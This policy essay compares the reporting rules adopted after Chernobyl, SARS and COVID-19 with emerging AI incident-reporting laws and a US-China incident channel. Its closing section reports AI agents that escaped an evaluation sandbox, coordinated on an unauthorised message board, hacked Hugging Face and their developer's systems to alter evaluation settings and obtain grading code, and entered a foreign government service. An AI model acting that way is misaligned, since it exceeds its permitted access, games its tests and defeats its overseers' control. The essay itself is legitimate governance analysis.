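A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next day but did not announce the accident until 28 April, after Swedish monitoring stations had detected the fallout. They knew enough to evacuate their own people, so their silence towards other countries was concealment, though it was brief.

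The Soviet Union had no treaty duty to report the accident, just as China had none to report SARS. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, had only non-binding guidelines, which it had drawn up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion:

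- On 5 May the leaders of the G7, a group of seven industrial countries, criticised the Soviet Union for not providing prompt information and called for a convention on reporting. At Japan's request, all member states received their text as the IAEA's *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986).
- On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international system for the safe development of nuclear power.
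- On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene experts to draft the agreements.
- From 21 July to 15 August experts from 62 countries, including the Soviet Union, the United States and China, negotiated in Vienna and agreed on a text by consensus.
- From 25 to 29 August Soviet specialists explained the accident at a separate technical review.
- On 26 September a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted the convention, along with another on emergency assistance.
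- On 27 October the notification convention came into force.

It took effect so quickly partly because only three states had to consent to it, whereas the Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications. The IAEA's staff had also supplied working drafts, according to the official record of the talks, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (IAEA, 1986). And governments left the hardest subjects for later, linking the existing treaties on liability for nuclear damage in 1988 and adopting a convention on nuclear safety only in 1994 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019).

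Under Article 2 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law), a state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any state that the accident may physically affect. It must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the radioactive release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. The convention also requires every party to have a contact point that others can reach at all times, as the IHR (2005) later did for disease.

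The duty to notify "forthwith" sets no deadline in hours, and it applies only to accidents that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. In the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1987), Italy objects that the duty depends on "the exclusive judgement of the country where the accident occurred".

Switzerland had proposed a trigger that would have been harder to evade. A government would have had to notify others whenever an accident led it to protect its own population from radiation. The evacuation of Pripyat on 27 April would have met that test. Austria and Italy supported the idea, but some experts argued that it went beyond their mandate. The Netherlands accepted the final wording on the understanding that it already implied such a trigger.

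The convention also gives other countries little help against a government that says nothing. Article 6 requires a state to answer questions promptly, as far as practicable, but only if it is already providing information. The IAEA passes on notifications, but the convention does not give it a power like WHO's to ask a government to verify an unofficial report. Argentina complained that the experts had dropped an article under which affected states would have sent the IAEA their own measurements of contamination.

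The longest dispute was over nuclear weapons. India, France, Japan and several others wanted the reporting duty to cover every kind of nuclear accident. The United States opposed including weapons, on national security grounds, until the day before the talks ended. Under the compromise, Article 3, states "may" report other accidents. India's expert called the result "flawed by congenital defects" but did not block it. A law review note, *Chernobyl*, later recommended extending the convention to lesser incidents.

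### Testing the premises

New rules followed concealment in all three cases, but only the nuclear talks clearly began because of it. The revision of the IHR had already been under way for eight years when SARS appeared. COVID-19 led to the talks that produced the 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement, but governments were responding to the whole pandemic, including the scramble for vaccines, and not only to what China had hidden.

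The amount of blame expressed during the talks varied more. According to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), the American delegate at Vienna, John Herrington, said that the session would have been unnecessary if one country had not failed to meet its international responsibilities. In the same speech he said that the United States was ready to sign the convention, as the Soviet delegate had said of his own country earlier that morning.

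Blame and rule-making overlapped only slightly during SARS. Accusations against China peaked in April 2003, and the main negotiations did not begin until November 2004. Only the two Assembly resolutions of May 2003 came during the period of open anger. With COVID-19, the overlap was much greater. Within eleven weeks in the spring of 2025, Missouri won its judgment against China, negotiators agreed on the Pandemic Agreement, the US and Chinese governments published rival accounts of the virus's origin, and the Assembly adopted the agreement.

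In each case the negotiators kept the accusation out of the legal text. The 1986 convention does not mention Chernobyl, and the rules made after SARS and COVID-19 contain no accusation against China. A state could therefore accept a rule that its own conduct had prompted without admitting fault.

Blame did not stop any of these rules, but its effect on their timing and strength is harder to judge. The nuclear convention took only five months, which is so fast for a treaty that blame can hardly have delayed it, and the public alarm behind the blame probably sped it up. Governments did weaken the convention, but the best-documented reason is military secrecy. The United States, which made the sharpest accusations in the opening debate, was also one of the states that had insisted on narrowing the duty to report.

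SARS probably hastened the IHR revision too. After WHO warned travellers away from affected regions, some governments resisted giving it more power. They were objecting to the cost of those warnings, and there is no record that they weakened the rules because others had accused China.

The evidence from COVID-19 is mixed. Disputes over fairness and money explain why the treaty missed its deadline. Mistrust may have helped defeat the stricter American proposals on reporting, since Beijing would have seen a Compliance Committee that heard complaints as a permanent tribunal for the kind of accusations it had faced since 2020. But the 48-hour limit on assessments also failed, even though both rich and developing countries had proposed it, so the role of mistrust remains unproven.

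The cases differ most on the last premise. Under the 1986 convention, the Soviet Union would have had to report Chernobyl at once, because a burning reactor could clearly contaminate other countries. Under the IHR (2005), China would have had to report the Guangdong outbreak at the end of January 2003. The changes made after COVID-19 largely failed to fix the main faults of January 2020.

| Case | Weak claim: same years | Middle claim: no delay or dilution | Strong claim: fault repaired |
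|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Holds | Probably holds, since the main known dilution protected weapons secrets | Mostly holds on paper |
| SARS, 2003–2005 | Holds, but most of the blame came before the main talks | Probably holds | Holds on paper |
| COVID-19, 2020–2025 | Holds | Unproven | Mostly fails |

### Research on crises and on public accusation

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the think tank Chatham House, explains why crises can produce rules that governments had resisted for years. A crisis shortens the time for decisions, weakens the states that would otherwise block an agreement, and makes inaction look worse than cooperation. The paper uses case studies of the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19, and also cites Chernobyl. It concludes that reform after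 a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

Chernobyl and SARS fit this pattern well, but COVID-19 fits it badly, because governments already had WHO, binding reporting rules and a worldwide network of contact points before the pandemic, and still fixed less than they had in 1986 or 2005. Wilkinson and colleagues treat COVID-19 as a cautionary tale and accept that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance". Their method cannot show how often a crisis leads to reform, because they chose a few famous crises and did not compare them with similar ones that led to no reform.

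Most research on whether public accusation, or "naming and shaming", changes a government's behaviour comes from the study of human rights. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) compared criticism by the United Nations, campaign groups and the news media with the later conduct of 145 governments between 1975 and 2000. Governments that were criticised often reduced some abuses while continuing or even increasing others. China behaved somewhat like this in 2003, when it released honest case numbers and threatened to imprison people who spread rumours.

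Who makes the accusation also seems to matter. In *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied the recommendations governments make to one another in United Nations human rights reviews. Governments went easier on their strategic partners, but they accepted criticism from partners more readily than similar criticism from other states. If disease reporting works the same way, the United States is badly placed to shame China into openness, and criticism from China's partners would achieve more but is less likely.

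These findings may not fully apply to outbreaks or accidents. A government that tortures prisoners usually wants to keep doing so, but one that hides an outbreak or an accident often has little to gain from hiding it once others know.

The Soviet Union became more open after the criticism of 1986. At the August review it gave a detailed account of mistakes in the reactor's design, operation and management. In October, before the convention was in force, it immediately told the IAEA about an accident on one of its nuclear submarines in the Atlantic, according to a UN record of a General Assembly debate. Gorbachev was already promoting openness at home, so foreign criticism was at most one of the causes.

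Critics also gave the Soviet Union credit for its disclosure. At the September session, West Germany thanked it for its frankness, and Britain praised it for not hiding the facts out of national pride. Italy complained of the early delay but acknowledged how much information had followed. Such credit can make a late confession worthwhile. WHO gave China some credit in April 2003, but in 2020 Tedros praised China before it had been open, so the praise gave Beijing no reason to disclose more.

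### Conditions that may explain the differences

Five conditions could explain why some talks repaired the fault and others did not.

| Condition | Chernobyl | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft ready beforehand | Guidelines written after 1979 | Detailed proposals from 2002 | Existing Regulations, but no draft treaty |
| A separate forum for inquiry | Technical review in August 1986 | No formal inquiry into China's conduct | Reviews of the response, and an unfinished inquiry into origins |
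| The accused state takes part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The accuser stays in | Yes | Yes | Until January 2025 |
| A cost that others must share | Distrust of nuclear power everywhere | Any trading city could be next | Deaths everywhere, but very unequal access to vaccines |

The accused state took part every time, so its participation cannot explain the different results. Its participation may still be necessary, because a reporting rule that left out the Soviet Union in 1986 or China in 2005 would not have covered the country whose silence had caused the problem.

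A ready draft saves time. The nuclear experts needed only four weeks, and Whelan, who chaired the IHR talks, thought WHO's working paper had been essential to meeting the deadline. But a draft does not guarantee agreement. The United States proposed complete legal wording on reporting in January 2022, more than two years before the amendments were due, and most of it failed.

The separate technical review helped in 1986 because it let governments ask what had gone wrong outside the convention negotiations. *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986), a report by a British participant, describes a crowded opening with television crews present. Experts had already agreed on the convention by then, so the Soviet Union did not have to defend its reactor and negotiate its future duties at the same meeting. But this timing also meant that the drafters could not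 use what the review revealed. SARS led to new rules without such an inquiry, and the stricter proposals after COVID-19 failed despite the inquiries, so a separate inquiry looks useful but neither necessary nor sufficient for new rules.

The dates do not support blaming the weak result after COVID-19 on the American withdrawal. The United States took part in the talks on the amendments and endorsed the outcome in June 2024, seven months before President Trump ordered the withdrawal. The proposals it cared most about had already failed by June. Its absence could have affected only the last stage of the Pandemic Agreement, though it has reduced the reach of both the agreement and the amendments.

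A better explanation is that in September 1986 the accusers needed the convention almost as much as the accused did. The world had 382 nuclear power plants, which supplied about 15 per cent of its electricity, and one delegate at the session told the IAEA that Chernobyl had dealt a "near-fatal blow" to nuclear energy. Governments that wanted to keep building reactors had to persuade their voters that they would hear of the next accident in time.

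The shared interest also limited the blame. *Papers show ministry played down Chernobyl nuclear disaster* describes declassified Japanese documents showing that the United States was at first reluctant to have the G7 criticise the Soviet Union, because the two countries were negotiating cuts in their nuclear arsenals. Japan and other G7 members were promoting nuclear power themselves. In August 1986 a joint American and Soviet committee on peaceful nuclear energy met for the first time in eight years.

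COVID-19 harmed every country, but governments did not all have the same interest in a reporting rule, because rich countries mainly wanted faster warnings and poorer ones wanted access to vaccines.

The kind of fault a disaster exposes may matter more than any of these five conditions. Chernobyl and SARS exposed a missing duty, which governments could fix by writing one. COVID-19 mostly exposed breaches of existing duties, along with some real gaps, such as the lack of a clear rule on sharing gene sequences. New wording does little about breaches, and governments left out stronger means of enforcement in both 2005 and 2024. If this is right, the first set of rules after a concealed disaster will usually fix more than the second, regardless of how bitter the argument around them is.

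### Objections

Three cases are too few to distinguish between six possible explanations. They are also not fully independent, since the rules that followed SARS shaped how governments judged China in 2020. The cases can refute the view that open accusation makes agreement impossible, since that takes only one counterexample, but they cannot show how often the two occur together or how much accusation worsens the agreements.

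The three cases are also a biased sample, since each is known partly because it led to a treaty or regulation. Other crises produced much less. After Guinea failed to report cholera in 1970, governments took 35 years to give WHO clear authority to use unofficial reports. Three Mile Island led to guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, but governments adopted binding rules only after a worse disaster seven years later. Three Mile Island is not a close match, because the release was small and the government did not hide the accident, but it shows that governments can leave a gap open even after experts have identified it. A full count of concealed disasters would probably include many more failures than the three cases suggest.

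Governments may also adopt a rule and then not use it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that nuclear plants produce. Russia denied being the source and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, set up a commission of Russian and European specialists to investigate. Masson and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne Concentrations and Chemical Considerations of Radioactive Ruthenium*, mapped the readings, traced them to the Southern Urals in Russia, and concluded that a major nuclear release had probably gone unreported.

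Even if they are right, Russia may not have broken the convention. The amounts of radioactive material that reached other European countries were too small to endanger health, so a government could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for its neighbours. Under the wording that Italy criticised in 1986, the government responsible for the plant makes that judgement first, and it can do so without telling anyone about the accident.

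## What a duty to notify AI incidents would have to define

A rule on reporting outbreaks has to specify what counts as an event, what triggers a report, who sends it, to whom and how fast, who may check it, and what protects the sender. Several jurisdictions have written such rules for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes or nearly causes serious harm. These laws require companies to report to their own regulators, but none requires one government to notify another.

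### The duties that exist

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. New York followed a month later.

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law took effect in January 2026 and compares it with New York's similar RAISE Act.

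The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report incidents, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains. Article 73 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of how people use them, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment has postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 73 will therefore probably have little effect before December 2027.

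The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives the details for general-purpose models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. After first reporting an incident, signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved it, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

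China relies mainly on its cybersecurity rules. New reporting measures took effect in November 2025 and apply to every network operator in the country, including foreign ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). For example, an operator must report a leak of more than one million people's personal information. DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) sets out the deadlines, which are the shortest in the table below.

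The Chinese measures do not single out AI. The regulator's explanation, published by Huanqiu as *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*, defines an incident as harm to networks, data or applications, and lists software defects and human error as causes alongside attacks. A malfunctioning AI system could therefore trigger the duty, but only if it harmed a network or the data or applications on it.

| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline |
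|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; if life is at imminent risk, 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large AI developers | State authorities | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
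| China, cybersecurity measures | Network operators | Provincial internet regulator | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| IHR (2005) | Governments | WHO | 24 hours after an assessment that should take no more than 48 |

The deadlines are hard to compare because they start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. The EU's begin when a company learns that its model was involved, so a slow internal investigation can delay the report, as a slow assessment can under the IHR. The Code limits this a little, because a company must report even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. Fifteen days is a long time for some of these events, since a thief who has stolen a model could copy it to several countries on the first day.

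China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, note that China's rules still deal mostly with harmful content and security breaches, and much less with catastrophes.

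### The event and the trigger

Experts do not agree on what an AI incident is. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 specialists in London in December 2025. They disagreed about whether incidents should include near misses, deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, or slow changes such as job losses.

The IHR (2005) avoided much of this by covering any event that "may constitute" an emergency, whatever its origin. The AI laws mostly wait for harm. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

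- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
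- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. If criminals stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would have no duty to tell the state. The 24-hour rule would not change this, because it applies only to an event that already meets one of the four definitions.

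The EU also defines a serious incident by its harms, which Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists as death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice seems to go further, because its five-day deadline covers the removal of weights from secure storage, whether a thief takes them or the model copies them out. But the Act's list does not mention such breaches, so a company could dispute whether it had to report one that had not yet caused harm.

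Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a test for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Is it an event that always requires escalation? These are help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft or escape of model weights, and a developer's loss of control.
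4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor considers them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The third criterion borrows from the IHR's Annex 2 list of diseases that governments must always report. The result is "escalate" if governments need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

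Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten incidents. Five came out as "escalate": a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, two Russian-linked disinformation operations, the mass production of sexualised fake images with the chatbot Grok, and psychological harm among chatbot users. Two came out as alerts: a platform for AI agents that exposed 1.5 million access tokens, and a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

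The test discarded the other three. One was military targeting, which existing laws exclude. Another was a school shooting. OpenAI had allegedly failed to alert the authorities to the attacker's violent conversations beforehand, but AI had not caused the harm. The last was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. This last result is worrying because doubt about the cause ended the assessment, whereas under the IHR an unknown cause is a reason to report an outbreak.

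Gomez and colleagues conclude that better triggers are not enough, because a trigger works only if the definitions behind it are clear and somebody holds the necessary data. They identify four patterns in current rules that let incidents go undetected, one of which is that triggers requiring confirmed harm miss dangerous events. A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon, or see the weights leave its servers, but it cannot see what happens next, and the people who later see the harm may not know where it came from. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and nobody can observe both the danger and its consequences. The IHR similarly require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

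Ten incidents are a small sample, and the people who designed the test also chose and judged the cases. Some results depend heavily on judgement. The fake images and the psychological harm were both classed as "escalate", although neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm and the severity scale has no rule for adding categories together. The finding about confirmed harm is more reliable because anyone can check it against the wording of the laws.

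A duty to report events may also not work for psychological harm, which has no definite start or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They propose that companies report when the rate of such harm rises above a normal level. Health workers already have a similar task under the IHR, but health services have long-standing definitions of diseases, while AI companies do not yet measure these harms in the same way.

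*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) suggests a different trigger for the United States. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose unacceptable risks. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. For example, if the case claimed that a model could not help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, the developer would have to report evidence that it could.

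This would catch many dangers before they caused harm. But the developer would write the claims, and could make them so vague that little evidence would weaken them. Ortega's proposal also covers only systems that the public can use, although he accepts that it could extend to systems that companies use internally. SB 53 already covers both, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

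### Who holds the evidence

An outbreak leaves evidence outside the government's control. Travellers carry the disease abroad, where doctors recognise the symptoms and laboratories can identify the virus, as happened in Thailand in January 2020. An AI incident inside a company may leave no evidence outside the company, because the logs, weights and test results are on servers it owns or rents.

Gomez and colleagues argue that early signs of danger are visible almost only to developers, who have the least reason to report them. They see this as a reason to make reporting compulsory. There are exceptions, including in their own sample, where intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian operations without data from AI companies.

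Even an honest developer may have only some of the information about an incident. The Future Society points out that developers understand their models while the businesses that build on them see the effects, and that confidentiality clauses in their contracts often stop them from sharing what they know. After an accident, each can plausibly say that the fault began elsewhere. A government reporting an outbreak similarly depends on its provinces for information, but it can order them to provide it.

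WHO can take an unofficial report to a government and expect a reply within 24 hours. The AI laws have only partial substitutes for this. Members of the public can report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The California law's section on reporting does not require a developer to confirm or deny what someone else has reported. The EU Code usefully requires companies to look for incidents in the news, police reports, research papers and public databases, and to help outsiders report them, but it leaves the company to investigate itself.

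Ortega would give the government agency much stronger powers. It could test the system at length, examine some of its internal workings and demand documents. It could then require every relevant company, not only the one that had the incident, to improve its safeguards. WHO has no comparable power over governments.

Employees may be the best outside check available now. Signatories of the EU Code promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information from their work about systemic risks, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. SB 53 has a separate route for employees' reports. In 2003 and 2019, doctors who spoke out without official approval gave the world some of its earliest reliable information about the outbreaks, and they had no such protection.

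### What protects a company that reports

A company that reports an incident may lose customers and face lawsuits, and its competitors may benefit. Under the IHR, countries are supposed to limit the trade restrictions they impose in response to an outbreak, but no law can require customers to stay with a company that reports an incident.

The AI laws offer other kinds of protection. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish only an annual summary that combines the reports and leaves out companies' names. In the EU, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Chinese operators face severe penalties if serious harm follows after they delay, falsify or conceal a report, as Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* explains. Those that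 took reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive lenient treatment or escape liability.

As written, the Chinese rule comes closest to what economic research on outbreak reporting recommends, because it increases the penalties for hiding an incident and offers leniency for reporting one. Whether it works depends on how often officials grant that leniency.

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that a reporting system rarely works for both learning from accidents and punishing those responsible. People who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer information. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore had NASA run its voluntary reporting system, because NASA does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity. Governments could likewise have a body that does not regulate AI collect voluntary reports of near misses, while keeping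 a duty to tell a regulator about the worst incidents.

Secrecy is easier to justify for AI incidents than it usually is for disease outbreaks. A description of how someone got around a model's safeguards may help others do the same, whereas news of an outbreak does not help the disease spread. Wei and Heim therefore distinguish safety hazards, which companies need to share so that others can learn, from security flaws, which are risky to share. California's officials must strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass on a report. But a company with something embarrassing to hide can give the same reasons for secrecy.

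A developer may also learn something dangerous without an accident. Suppose a company testing an unreleased model discovers a weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet. It would have good reason to tell its own government first and keep the details secret, since publishing them could help attackers.

Such a discovery would not meet any of SB 53's four definitions, because it would involve no theft, loss of control, deception or harm. But people in every country depend on this cryptography, and none of the AI laws specifies which other governments to warn. WHO can alert every government to an outbreak at once through its secure website.

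### Notification between governments

California's law allows officials to send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. Reports in the EU and China go to their own authorities. Nobody has the job of collecting such reports from governments, checking them and warning everyone else. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and has designed a common reporting format, which the EU tries to follow. Neither the monitor nor the format obliges governments to report anything.

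*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a modest start. The paper offers provisional ideas and came out after President Trump's 2026 summit in Beijing, but before the two countries agreed on a channel in September 2026. Under the proposal, either government could tell the other about a sudden AI event that endangered lives or property and needed an urgent, large-scale response. Examples include a malfunctioning autonomous system, stolen model weights spreading around the world, and a compromised AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries.

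The existing hotlines are poorly suited to this. A call on the line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice. China did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the collision of two aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the new channel because political disputes often disrupt military contacts first. One option is for the US State Department to run it with technical help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and for China's foreign ministry to do so with help from its internet regulator. Regular exchanges outside emergencies would keep the channel working.

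Use of the channel would be voluntary. Messages would contain technical facts without saying who was to blame, and the two governments would deal with openly hostile acts by a state outside the channel. Keeping accusations out has worked before, since neither the IHR nor the 1986 nuclear convention names a culprit. But in the first hours of a cyberattack, a government may not know whether it faces a malfunction, a criminal or a foreign army, so it may not know whether the incident belongs in the channel.

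A voluntary channel also does not resolve the reporting dilemma. A government would use it when it wanted help or expected others to find out anyway, and could stay silent when a report would reveal a weakness that nobody else had noticed. Karson and Koh answer that the channel requires little and that both governments increasingly fear the same accidents. Those reasons make it worth having, though it may fail in the cases that matter most.

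Other proposals are broader and more binding. The Future Society's report recommends compulsory reporting of severe incidents, voluntary reporting of near misses, and shared international databases. It also warns that reporting rules without enforcement document incidents faster but do not prevent them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a study led by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, argues for a system centred on the United Nations. Its reason is that AI models and data cross borders so easily that no country can control the risks alone or avoid them.

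The strongest reason for a wider system is that a channel between two governments would leave out most of the people an incident could harm. Many of them live in countries that have no leading AI company and would learn of the danger last. But a global treaty would take much longer to negotiate, and even a binding duty may carry no penalties, as under the IHR. Governments would probably also insist on excluding military AI, as the United States did with nuclear weapons in 1986.

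Any of these arrangements would depend on what companies had told their own governments. The diplomats of 1903 saw the same weakness in disease reporting, and Karson and Koh admit that domestic reporting in the United States and China is still underdeveloped. If national laws continued to require reports only after a death or an injury, a government could fully meet an international duty and still have nothing to report when someone stole a dangerous model.

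## Blame and rule-making after the AI agent break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 AI agents run by the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By the end of November California had sued OpenAI, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. The break-in is the first prominent AI incident that can be used to test the three claims about blame and rule-making, but it is an easy test because governments mostly blamed the company rather than one another.

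### How the break-in came to light

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation and had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

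OpenAI has also disclosed a breach of its own systems. In an account that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The company called the break-in a "warning shot".

Other incidents crossed borders. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that in June, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. The Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) wrote that American models had attacked digital infrastructure in the United States and Mexico, and that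 the developers had been slow to find out. The newspaper has an interest in embarrassing American companies, but the Australian case supports the point that foreign systems were at risk.

These were cases of loss of control, and the known failures were in containing the agents and noticing what they did. Being slow to discover an incident is different from knowing about it and concealing it. The break-in is therefore evidence of how governments respond to an AI incident, but it provides little evidence of how they would respond to one that somebody had hidden.

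METR gave outsiders a second account within about two months of the break-in. By contrast, international experts did not begin their joint study of COVID-19 in Wuhan until early 2021. But METR's inquiry was no substitute for a duty to warn. No law required the US government to tell Australia or Mexico about American models in their systems. Even California's incident law would not cover most intrusions that hurt nobody.

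### Whom governments blamed

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads the talks with China on AI, made the clearest statement from Washington. In a television interview on 21 September, he said that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was responsible for what happened at Hugging Face. He added that AI laboratories were free to slow down whenever they liked. In the same interview, he announced that the United States and China would set up an emergency line for AI incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

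California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research and therefore does not cover this kind of testing. If they are right, the incidents exposed a duty missing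 from the rules, as Chernobyl and SARS did.

This blame is mainly for having an incident rather than for hiding one. Regulators can hardly ignore agents that attack other people's computers. But a company that has had a similar incident might keep it secret after seeing OpenAI and Anthropic face investigation over events they had disclosed. The Commission could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency, as China's cybersecurity rules allow.

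Washington and Beijing did not quarrel publicly over the break-in. Their September statements on AI, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mention neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), President Xi Jinping said during his visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, while President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Xi's remark could apply equally to OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory.

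China had little reason to accuse the United States. Chinese systems were not among the known targets, Chinese developers could have a similar accident, and China was preparing for a state visit. The US government could blame OpenAI's managers without admitting that its own rules were too weak.

The two governments did accuse each other over other matters. In November Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, and that an American lead was the best defence. That month China's foreign ministry dismissed an American spying allegation connected with the chipmaker Nvidia as a smear. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the allegation did not come up when Trump and Xi met that week. Like the negotiators in the health and nuclear talks, they kept a current accusation out of their discussions.

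### The dialogue and the incident channel

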